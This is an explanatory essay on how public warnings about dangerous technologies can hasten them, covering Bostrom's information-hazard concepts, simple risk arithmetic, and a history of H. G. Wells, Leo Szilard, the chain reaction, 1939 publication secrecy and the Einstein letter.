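# Warnings about dangerous technologies that sped up their development

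## How a warning can speed up what it warns about

People who warn the public about a dangerous technology usually want others to abandon it, delay it or prepare for it. Sometimes the warning reaches someone who then builds the technology, or who builds it sooner than they otherwise would have. Writers have told this story about the atomic bomb, several biological weapons programmes and the founding of the leading AI companies. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second-in-command of al-Qaeda, told it about his own organisation in an April 1999 letter, which Peter Bergen quotes in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*. He wrote that "we only became aware of" chemical and biological weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them".

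It is not obvious how a warning could speed up the development of the technology it warns about. Such a warning contains no instructions, and often only information that a determined reader could find in a library, so it adds little to what anyone can know.

### Hazards from true information

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition requires only a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, according to a summary of the concept for the research group Convergence Analysis. The summary suggests the term "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody can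 name a specific way the harm would come about, so that "information hazard" does not cover all of biology.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. The most obvious form is specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Public warnings seldom contain such data, but they often contain ideas. An idea hazard is the risk that comes from spreading a general idea without the details needed to carry it out. His example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A suitably prepared developer may need no further guidance, because such a person can work out the details. A demonstration that something is possible can have the same effect.

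An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that has already been published. Bostrom thinks a public idea can still do further harm. Thousands of dangerous possibilities are in print, and how much people discuss one of them is a clue to how promising it is.

With a signalling hazard, the risk comes from what a statement or action reveals about the person behind it. Bostrom gives the example of able researchers who avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and so leave an important field unstudied. The same applies to governments. A state that renounces a weapon, or whose scientists suddenly stop publishing on a subject, may show its rivals how valuable it thinks the weapon is.

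Keeping quiet can also be risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) adds that after a result is released, a public row over whether scientists should have released it publicises the result and shows bad actors which approaches experts find most frightening.

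### The search for a way to do harm

According to Bostrom, attention alone can be dangerous because it helps an attacker choose a method. Someone who wants to do damage has countless options and must find out which is most likely to work, which Bostrom calls a "vast search task". A credible warning shortens that search. If a country's experts concentrate their public discussion on defending against viruses, an attacker can infer that viruses are a better place to look than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The attacker has learned nothing about how to make anything, but can now ignore most of the options. Bostrom also points out that the better defenders become at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

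The strength of this argument depends on whether choosing what to build was the hard part. A group that has already settled on a weapon but lacks the skill to make it gains little from hearing that the weapon is fearsome. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people are skilled enough to apply published knowledge but not to have discovered it. Publication helps these people most. Shevlane and Dafoe had scientific papers in mind. A bare warning suggests a direction but no method, so it presumably gives the most help to more capable people, who could do the work but had not thought of doing it. Lewis and colleagues consider the number of adversaries. If there are only a few, all of them expert, they probably know already. If there are many and most are unsophisticated, publicity is risky even for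 an insight that is easy to rediscover, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

Practitioners disagree about whether warnings give terrorists new ideas. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) surveyed 186 American officials who worked on homeland security in government and industry. One described a standing controversy between colleagues who are sure that "we will give terrorists ideas" and others who assume the terrorists have already had those ideas and who would rather use the knowledge to fix the weakness.

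Shapiro and Siegel lean towards openness because defenders also search for weak points. In their model, a government and a terrorist group both search over a number of periods, and any general information the government releases speeds up both searches. The longer the terrorists search, the more weak points the government can find and repair, so at some stage they do better to stop and attack the best target they have found. If the government searches much faster than the terrorists, releasing information pushes them towards early attacks on lesser targets. Any release would be a mistake if the terrorists were much faster, but Shapiro and Siegel consider this highly unlikely because small underground groups can do almost no research. They grant that larger groups with a safe haven can do a good deal.

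This is a fair reply to Bostrom when a weakness can be repaired, but it is much less comforting when the weakness can't be. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether scientists should have published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. They answer that publication would have increased the power of countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping either country defend itself.

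Bostrom applies the worry to his own field, the study of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He thinks this work could do more harm than good, because a person thinking about dangers may have a good idea, feel tempted to share it, and create a hazard by doing so. He does not believe this is the usual result, but he gives very little argument, writing only that "one likes to believe" such investigations reduce risk on balance. He comes closest to giving a reason at the end of the paper, where he says that ignorance has its own dangers, often greater than those of knowledge, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. That claim is about information in general, and whether it holds for warnings about weapons has to be tested against the historical cases.

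### False alarms

Bostrom limits his definition to true information because many of the ways false information does harm are obvious. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but it leaves out a large part of this subject, since governments act on what they believe. A mistaken report that an enemy is building a weapon can start a weapons programme as effectively as a correct one. Bostrom notes that many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear turned out to be unfounded, though he judges it reasonable given the evidence they had when the project began.

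False alarms need separate treatment because their harms and remedies differ from those of true warnings. If a rival really is building a weapon, a warning that sets off a competing programme may at least provide some protection. If the rival is not building one, the programme creates a weapon the world might have gone without for years. Someone with a true warning has to decide whether to share it, with whom and in how much detail. The remedy for a false alarm is better intelligence and a willingness to stop once the error comes to light, rather than discretion. True and false warnings often arrive together. For example, physicists could make an atomic bomb, as warned, but Germany was not about to build one.

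### Four channels from warning to weapon

The most obvious way a warning can speed up a dangerous technology is by showing a hostile actor where to look, and Bostrom wrote the search argument with such an adversary in mind. Because this person wants to cause harm, everything the warner says about how bad the harm would be gives them more reason to pursue the technology.

A warning can also speed up development by appealing to ambition. Someone who wishes no harm may hear that a technology would transform the world, focus on its power and discount the danger. An idea hazard is enough to cause this, and so is a novel or a newspaper article. Bostrom calls the result a "development hazard", in which progress in a field creates capabilities that have bad consequences, even without an enemy. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise suggest that their analysis of attackers extends to people who use a technology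 negligently or put other goals ahead of the risks.

A state may also build a dangerous technology for fear that a rival will build it first. The warning is often addressed to the government that then acts, and it need not be public. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) retells how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on nuclear chain reactions, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more. Few would stop publishing unless he explained the danger, but explaining it spread the knowledge he wanted to contain. He then enlisted Albert Einstein, and they wrote to President Roosevelt. After some committee work and prodding from the British, the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. The lack of any defence matters a great deal here. A government can order a repair when it learns of a flaw in its software,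 but it has few options when it learns of an enemy's atomic bomb, and the one that looks most like protection is to build its own as a deterrent.

The last channel involves people who accept the warning completely. They agree that the technology is dangerous, but conclude that somebody will build it anyway and that it had better be somebody careful. A more persuasive warning produces more of these people, and only one of them has to act. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse" in groups whose members share a goal but judge the evidence differently: if each member can act alone, the chance that somebody acts approaches certainty as the group grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning convinces 100 capable people, and that each independently has a 2% chance of deciding to build the technology safely. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 87%, even if all the others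 firmly believe that nobody should.

These channels reinforce one another. The careful builder's progress frightens a rival, and the rival's programme shows ambitious people that the technology can be built. The same person may also move from one channel to another, which makes motives hard to establish afterwards.

### Exposure, motive, action and the counterfactual

It is easier to tell a story about a warning that backfired than to check it. Lewis and colleagues state in one sentence that the Geneva protocols' repudiation of biological weapons inspired Japan to develop them, and that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They cite one source for each claim and do not ask what Japan or al-Qaeda would have done otherwise. Both claims may be right, but checking them requires asking four questions about each case.

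The first step is to establish whether the people who built the technology encountered the warning before they began. A diary entry or a dated letter is good evidence that they did. High book sales are weak evidence, since they show only that the builders could have read the warning.

The question of motive is whether the warning changed people's reasons for doing the work. Memoirs are not fully reliable on this, because it is flattering to remember having acted to prevent something worse. A motive can also stop applying while the work continues. Bostrom reports that the physicist Richard Feynman still thought he had been right to join the Manhattan Project, given the fear of a German bomb. But Feynman thought he had failed morally later, by not reconsidering once it was clear that Hitler had no bomb and that the Allies could beat Germany without one.

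The test of action is whether the warning was followed by concrete steps, such as providing money, staff or laboratories, or issuing orders. A leader who reads an alarming article and expresses interest but does nothing more has not accelerated anything.

Most of the stories are weak on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had given the warning. A warning accelerated a technology if the technology arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, or if more actors pursued it. If the same people would have built the same thing in the same year anyway, the warning made no difference, even if they sincerely credit it. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the equivalent question about research, which is whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it independently, hearing of it from other attackers, or learning it from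 another research group that was about to publish.

They make an exception for a scientist deciding whether to publish. They argue that the scientist should ignore the excuse that a competitor will publish soon, and should ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt, since otherwise every laboratory can point to the next one. That is sound advice for the scientist, but a historian asking whether a particular warning changed events has to take into account the competitor who really was about to publish.

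### What it takes to break even

A warning that speeds up an attacker may still be worth giving if it helps defenders more. Shapiro and Siegel analyse the simplest version of this tradeoff, in which releasing information about a target makes terrorists more likely to know of it but makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. Whether the release helps depends on which effect is larger. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show how much the answer depends on what would have happened without the warning.

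An adversary has 40 possible ways of doing harm and the resources to pursue 4 of them. Only one of the 40 is potent, and the adversary does not know which. Choosing blindly, they have a 10% chance of pursuing it, and they succeed half the time if they do, so the risk is 5%. Then an expert warns the public about the potent option, and the chance that the adversary pursues it rises to 90%. If defences do not change, the risk is now 45%, nine times what it was. To bring it back to 5%, defenders must cut the adversary's chance of success from 50% to about 5.6%.

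If the adversary instead starts with a good idea of where to look, and has a 60% chance of choosing the potent option unprompted, the risk before the warning is 30%. After the warning, the risk is again 45% if nobody improves the defences, but cutting the chance of success to about 33% is now enough to offset the increase.

| Situation | Chance of pursuit | Chance of success | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
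| Uninformed adversary, no warning | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Same adversary, warning, old defences | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Same adversary, warning, break-even defences | 90% | 5.6% | 5% |
| Informed adversary, no warning | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Same adversary, warning, old defences | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Same adversary, warning, break-even defences | 90% | 33% | 30% |

Under the rule behind the table, defenders break even when they reduce the chance of success to *s* × *p* / *q*, where *p* is the chance of pursuit before the warning, *q* is the chance after it, and *s* is the original chance of success. They have to cut the chance of success by almost nine-tenths against the uninformed adversary, but by only a third against the informed one. Shapiro and Siegel conclude more generally that releasing information is more attractive when terrorists probably knew it already. To judge this roughly, they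 suggest asking whether a casual observer could spot the weakness or, if not, whether a directed internet search would find it.

Real adversaries include both the informed and the uninformed. With one of each, the expected number of successful attacks without a warning is 0.05 plus 0.30, or 0.35. After a warning, each has a 90% chance of pursuing the potent option, so defenders break even if they hold its success rate to about 19%. A defender who considered only the informed adversary would have accepted 33%, and the warning would have increased the expected number of successful attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this mistake, saying that one should look at the whole population of wrongdoers and not just the most capable.

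The benefit of a warning also depends on what the defenders would have done without it. If they already knew of the danger, the defences they would have built anyway don't count as a benefit of the warning. Suppose that without any public warning they would have cut the success rate from 50% to 20%. The risk from the uninformed adversary would then have been 2%, and a warning would have to lower the success rate to about 2.2% to keep the risk the same.

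Timing also works against the warner, because an adversary can change plans in an afternoon, while a vaccine or a new building standard takes years. The risk stays at the higher figure until the defence arrives. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise disclosing hazardous information in whatever way puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. In the example, however, the other 39 options do no harm. If the adversary would have done real damage with one of those, drawing the adversary towards the potent option adds less to the total than the table shows.

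## H. G. Wells, Leo Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction, 1914–1938

The earliest well-known case begins with H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, about a war fought with atomic bombs. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which real atomic bombs depend. Accounts differ on how much the book influenced him. The Nuclear Museum writes in its online history that the novel "triggered a fascination with atomic energy" in Szilard. Rod Adams, in *Anniversary*, an American Nuclear Society article marking eighty years since the idea, reports that Szilard considered the story mere fiction and gave it no credit. Szilard's own descriptions of the book's effect on him varied, and they offer some support to both accounts.

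### A novel about atomic war

Wells took his science from Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had helped work out how radioactive elements decay. He dedicated *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that long passages of the story came from its eleventh chapter. In May 1914, a reviewer traced the novel's atomic bomb to Soddy's book in a notice now online as Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*. The idea that atoms hold enormous energy, and that somebody might learn to release it, was therefore in print before Wells wrote his novel.

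Early in the story, a professor in Edinburgh shows his audience a bottle containing about fourteen ounces of uranium. He tells them that its atoms hold as much energy as 160 tons of coal, but that no one yet knows how to release it faster. In 1933 a young scientist called Holsten finds out how. Atomic engines reach industry twenty years later, making a few people very rich and throwing millions out of work. War breaks out in 1956 between the Central European powers and an alliance that includes France and England. Aircraft drop atomic bombs on Paris and Berlin, and later on the Dutch dykes. With civilisation close to collapse, the world's rulers meet at Brissago, above Lake Maggiore, and set up a world government.

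Wells's bombs bear little resemblance to real ones. They contain an invented element, Carolinum, which goes on exploding long after it lands and loses half its power every seventeen days. One detail does resemble a chain reaction. A substance that Wells calls the "inducive" starts the outer layer of the Carolinum decaying, and the decay releases more inducive, which carries the process inwards. There is little evidence that Szilard's idea came from this passage, which he does not mention when he summarises the plot. Wells also gives no hint of what an inducive might be, so the novel was at most an idea hazard.

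Although atomic bombs burn cities in The World Set Free, it is not clear that Wells meant the novel as a warning about atomic energy. In a preface written in 1921, he directed the warning at governments. His main thesis was that science had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that keeping them would bring disaster and perhaps destroy humanity. He wrote in the same preface that atomic energy would be the "crowning revolution in human potentialities". He also admitted that his ending, in which enlightened rulers agree to remake the world, had so far remained a dream. The book offers hope as well as a warning, and a physicist who accepted all of it would have had no reason to avoid atomic research. He would even have had some reason to take it up, since the bombs in the story frighten the world into peace.

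On the evening after his discovery, Holsten wonders whether he should publish. He imagines a secret association of wise men who would look after the work until the world was ready for it. Then he reflects that if he burned his papers, "some other man would be doing this" within twenty years.

### From Berlin to Southampton Row

Szilard recorded his recollections on tape in about 1960, and his widow, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, later edited the tapes with Kathleen Winsor for his *Reminiscences* (1968). He recalled reading Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932, before he had worked in nuclear physics. It made a very great impression on him, but he did not regard it as "anything but fiction", and it did not make him wonder whether such things could happen.

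In the same year, Szilard talked with Otto Mandl, an Austrian timber merchant who had bought the exclusive right to publish Wells in German. Mandl believed that people need danger and heroism, and that they would keep fighting wars until they found another outlet for that need. He proposed an enterprise to leave the Earth. Szilard replied that he was not sure he agreed, but that if he ever did, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system.

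Szilard's remarks fit awkwardly with his claim that the novel had set off no such thoughts. They treat atomic energy as a possibility, at least for the sake of argument, and he made them to Mandl, Wells's German publisher. Mandl's widow, the pianist Lili Kraus, later confirmed that the two men had discussions of this kind. She could hardly have known what Szilard thought about afterwards, and he said that he put both the conversation and the book out of his mind for a year.

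Szilard left Germany in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler took power. In London he helped to find posts for other refugee scholars, and he was thinking of moving into biology when he read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day. In Leicester on 11 September, Rutherford had dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine". According to Adams, the report in *The Times* gave his reasoning. Physicists were breaking up nuclei with protons, which the nucleus repels because both carry a positive charge. Driving enough protons at the target took far more energy than the broken nuclei released.

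Szilard thought about the remark as he walked around London, and while crossing Southampton Row he saw a way round the difficulty. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could trigger another nucleus, and the process would keep itself going. If the number doubles at every step, a single neutron leads to about a thousand after ten steps and about 10²⁴ after eighty, which is close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. But the lump has to be large enough, or too many neutrons escape through its surface before they hit a nucleus.

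UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an exhibit from the library that holds his papers, notes that nobody knows exactly where Szilard crossed the road, and historians dispute the date. But in every version he gave, Rutherford's remark was the immediate stimulus. The remark was an eminent scientist's assurance that the technology would not work, rather than a warning that it was dangerous.

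### What Szilard took from Wells

Szilard gave a second account in *England 1933* (1967), a memoir draft marked "Book 1960". He wrote there too that it did not occur to him when he read the novel that it might be a prophecy. The published memoir mentions only a chain reaction when it describes the idea he had in the street, but according to the draft, he saw at once that it might be possible to produce energy on an industrial scale "and construct atomic bombs". The possibility became "a sort of obsession" and led him into nuclear physics.

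In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes combines both accounts when he describes the crossing. He joins words from the published memoir to the sentence about bombs from the draft, as if they were a single statement by Szilard. The result is more dramatic than either source. In the draft, though, Szilard's obsession is with the chain reaction, and he dates it from the autumn of 1933, not from his reading of Wells.

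Both accounts are recollections from more than 25 years later. A letter that Szilard wrote on 17 March 1934, five days after his first patent application, is better evidence. It survives in his correspondence with Britain's General Electric Company (1934). He was sending the company's head, Sir Hugo Hirst, a book by H. G. Wells as holiday reading, and he recommended the opening of the first chapter, where Holsten makes his discovery. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he had reason to believe that the writers might forecast industrial uses better than the scientists. He said physicists had conclusive arguments against atomic power, but he thought they might "miss the point".

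The letter confirms that Szilard had read *The World Set Free* and that in the spring of 1934, within six months of his idea, he was using it to interest a possible backer. He recommended the pages about a new source of energy and told Hirst that the rest of the book was "rather boring", though in old age he remembered the chapters on the war as vivid and realistic. He may simply have been tactful with a businessman. Still, he was using the novel to promote his idea, so if it encouraged him at all, it did so by appealing to ambition.

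Szilard explicitly credited Wells with influencing only one decision, to keep the patent secret. He said he understood what a weapon based on the chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", and so he did not want the patent to become public. In 1957, however, when Samuel Glasstone asked him about the patent, he said he had kept it secret because he was convinced that a chain reaction could set off violent explosions. The editors' extract from that reply does not mention a novel. The two explanations are compatible, since a physicist could work out the explosion for himself, and Wells had shown Szilard what a war with such explosives might look like.

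### The secret patent

Under British law at the time, an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government. Szilard divided his application in two. The part on making radioactive elements with neutrons became an ordinary public patent. He assigned the part on the chain reaction to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. The Patent Office accepted the chain-reaction patent in 1936 but did not publish it until September 1949.

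Szilard's 1934 proposal would have been little use to a bomb-maker. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined it on his blog Restricted Data and found that it described neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into large pieces, so Szilard relied on other nuclear reactions. In his main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and releases another pair, which goes back to the carbon. The number of particles never grows, so the reaction cannot run away, and each round yields roughly a hundredth of the energy of one fission. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one free neutron into two, which would produce a growing chain, but Wellerstein calculated that this reaction uses up energy. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934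 to see Szilard as something of a crank.

Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard's patents, objected in the comments. He pointed out that the beryllium reaction should have released energy according to the atomic masses published at the time, so the mistake was in other people's measurements. Szilard also remembered that the published mass of helium was wrong. Dannen added that Szilard had named uranium as a candidate and had written that above a critical thickness "I can produce an explosion". Wellerstein replied that Szilard picked uranium for the wrong reason, because it is naturally radioactive, and that picking the correct guesses out of many incorrect ones is a bad way to write history.

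Wellerstein is more convincing about the patent itself, but Dannen's quotation helps to explain Szilard's motive. Szilard believed in 1934 that he might be describing an explosive, and he kept the patent secret for that reason.

Szilard may also have meant the secret patent to get the British authorities to look at the idea and perhaps pay for research, as Wellerstein suggested in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Grace was investigating the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that nobody can be sure whether Szilard wanted to keep the idea from the world or bring it to the attention of the military, and that the patent did neither. The patent stayed secret, but other physicists reached the same idea without it.

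### Five years without a chain reaction

Szilard acted on his idea but got very little help. He tried to interest the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett. Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard then planned to hire someone to test all 92 known elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for the £2,000 it would cost. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

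The General Electric Company also turned Szilard down. He had shown its researchers only his method of making radioactive substances for medicine, keeping the larger applications for later. In July 1934 they replied that the method contained nothing really new and would have no practical value. They estimated that it would yield no more than one radioactive atom for every 10¹³ particles fired, and Szilard answered that they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million. In October the company apologised for a mistake about who had discovered what, but did not change its decision.

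That summer Szilard borrowed radium from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London and worked there with a young physicist, T. A. Chalmers. They showed that beryllium gives off neutrons when exposed to radium's gamma rays. The work earned Szilard a reputation and then a fellowship at Oxford. When he moved to America in 1938, he was still looking for a way to produce a chain reaction. His last hope was indium, which behaved oddly when bombarded with neutrons, but two weeks of experiments at Rochester, New York, showed that the behaviour had an ordinary explanation. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work.

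If the story had ended there, it would be one of a man who read a novel, had an idea and gave it up.

### The discovery in Berlin

In the same month, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 from the physicist Eugene Wigner. He realised at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons, and that this could be the reaction he had been looking for. He recalled that all Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". On 26 January he cabled London to cancel his letter and keep the patent.

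Hahn's discovery of fission, on which the bomb depended, grew out of research that Enrico Fermi began in Rome in 1934 by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Fermi had split uranium nuclei without realising it and thought he had made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Hahn was not following Szilard, whose chain-reaction patent was still secret, and neither Szilard's idea nor Wells's novel is known to have influenced the earlier work.

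Szilard's head start on the chain reaction made very little difference. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934, though he did little with it. After the news of fission spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Ord concludes that anyone who knew about fission could very easily think of it. Wells's Holsten had expected someone to repeat his discovery within twenty years, but if Szilard had gone into biology in 1933, physicists would have lacked the idea of a chain reaction for perhaps a few days in early 1939.

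If Weizmann had found the £2,000, a search through all 92 elements would eventually have reached uranium. Dannen argues that Szilard would then have discovered the neutrons from fission, because he was looking for neutrons. That might have happened in the mid-1930s, leaving Germany several years of peace in which to use the result. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad for this reason that he had not begun the search in Britain. Wellerstein is more doubtful. He told Grace that Szilard meant to start far from uranium in the periodic table and was not an especially clever experimentalist. Nobody can settle this, but there was a real danger that an early search would have helped Hitler, and it was avoided because Szilard lacked money, not because he was cautious.

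Little of the popular story is supported by the evidence. Szilard read the novel, remembered it, and used it to promote his idea, but he denied that it started him thinking about whether atomic energy was possible. Rutherford's speech did that. Even if his denial was mistaken and the book had prepared the ground, the bomb still depended on a later discovery that other people made for other reasons. Szilard did say that Wells made him want to keep the chain reaction secret, which would have slowed development.

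If *The World Set Free* hastened the atomic bomb at all, it did so by making Szilard quicker to take alarm in 1939. After five years of thinking about chain reactions, he was, in Wellerstein's judgement, better prepared than anyone to see what fission might mean, and by then he was afraid of Germany. Within weeks of learning about fission he was urging other physicists not to publish, and that summer he asked Einstein to help warn governments.

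## Warnings of a German atomic bomb and of a missile gap

After the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He tried to stop physicists from publishing their findings about neutrons, and when that failed he warned governments. Germany never attempted a bomb on the scale required, so the warning was a false alarm. Fear of a German bomb did help to bring about the American one, but the letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt contributed much less than its reputation suggests.

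### The publication dispute of 1939

Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to measure that number and keep it secret. He gave a full account of what followed in his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, a volume on refugee scholars, though he recorded them some twenty years later. He most needed to reach Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who was by then at Columbia University in New York. But Szilard caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington.

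Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi to keep quiet. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi never changed the positions they took that day. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

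On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot and proposed that nobody publish if the neutrons were detected. A month later, he and Walter Zinn detected them in a single afternoon, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Fermi's team found them too. Both groups sent their results to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Szilard and Edward Teller argued against publishing. Fermi favoured it but agreed to go along with the majority.

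Then they heard that Joliot's team had sent the same discovery to *Nature*, which printed it on 18 March. Fermi now saw no sense in holding back. Szilard argued that Joliot had taken only the first step, and that if the Americans stayed silent they would know his results while he did not know theirs, so he would eventually have to stop publishing too. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department, who after a few weeks chose to publish everything. According to Szilard, Pegram relied on Rabi's mistaken conclusion that the secret was out. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, but Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, under a pledge of secrecy.

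Columbia's decision probably mattered little, because Joliot did not wait for it. On 22 April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was about one too high but correctly implied that a chain reaction was possible. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, writes that this paper had exactly the effect on German scientists that Szilard had feared. Around the same time, the Hamburg physicist Paul Harteck told the military authorities in Berlin that the new physics would probably yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". On 29 April a group of German scientists met under the Ministry of Education to form a committee that became known as the Uranium Club.

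Katja Grace's study of Szilard goes further and concludes, in MIRI's summary, that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. That is probably too strong a claim about Germany. Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, several physicists had thought of the chain reaction within about a week of each other, and Szilard's experiment took an afternoon once he had the equipment. If Joliot had kept quiet, German physicists would very likely have measured the neutrons themselves, perhaps some months later.

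### Whether secrecy slowed Germany

Szilard had more success in keeping research secret in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. Graphite works only if it absorbs few neutrons. That spring Fermi measured the absorption, and Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi did not publish. German physicists mismeasured graphite's absorption, perhaps because their samples were impure, and used heavy water instead, which they took from a plant in occupied Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant. Ord notes that the Germans never discovered their mistake about graphite.

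Soviet physicists also worked out how well graphite performs, and they published the answer in the *Physical Review* in 1940, so Szilard's secrecy did not keep it from anyone who read the journal carefully. As far as Ord can tell, nobody who needed the answer noticed it. A paper by Fermi might have attracted more attention, so the secrecy may still have helped keep Germany from building a reactor.

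In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton realised that a reactor would convert some of its uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which might itself undergo fission. Szilard also persuaded Turner not to publish, but this gained very little time, because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had the same idea in Germany by July.

Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but that this may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This verdict is fair, since the precaution took little effort and would have been valuable if Germany had been close to success. But Alex Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign also primed other physicists to think about weapons. It also produced the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan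 Project.

### The Einstein letter

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that a reactor made of graphite and uranium looked promising. He and Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove to Long Island to see him. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction but saw at once what it implied. He first planned to write to a Belgian minister. Then Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal, and Sachs offered to deliver a letter to the President in person.

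The letter, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed, is dated 2 August 1939. It told Roosevelt that physicists would probably soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, and that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. One such bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the port and some of the land around it. Einstein asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, attention to uranium supplies, and help finding money for experiments.

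Only the last paragraph of Einstein's letter concerned German research. He wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. A reader could easily conclude that Germany was building a bomb, though Einstein did not claim this. The false alarm thus came from facts that were true or nearly true and an inference about what Germany would do next.

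The letter's immediate effects were small, although the usual account, which Physics World repeats, is that it "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". Sachs did not see Roosevelt until October. Roosevelt then appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October. Szilard and his friends had meant to ask only for the government's blessing, so that they could raise private money, but the conversation turned to funds. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, told them that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good, and that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner said politely that if this was so, perhaps the Army could manage with a smaller budget, and Adamson replied that they could have their $2,000.

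The committee eventually provided $6,000, which arrived in the spring of 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments between the end of June 1939 and that spring to see whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Although he had campaigned against publication, he responded by writing a paper on how to build a graphite reactor and sending it to the *Physical Review*. Einstein told the White House that the paper would be published unless someone held it up. This led to another meeting and a request that Szilard delay the paper.

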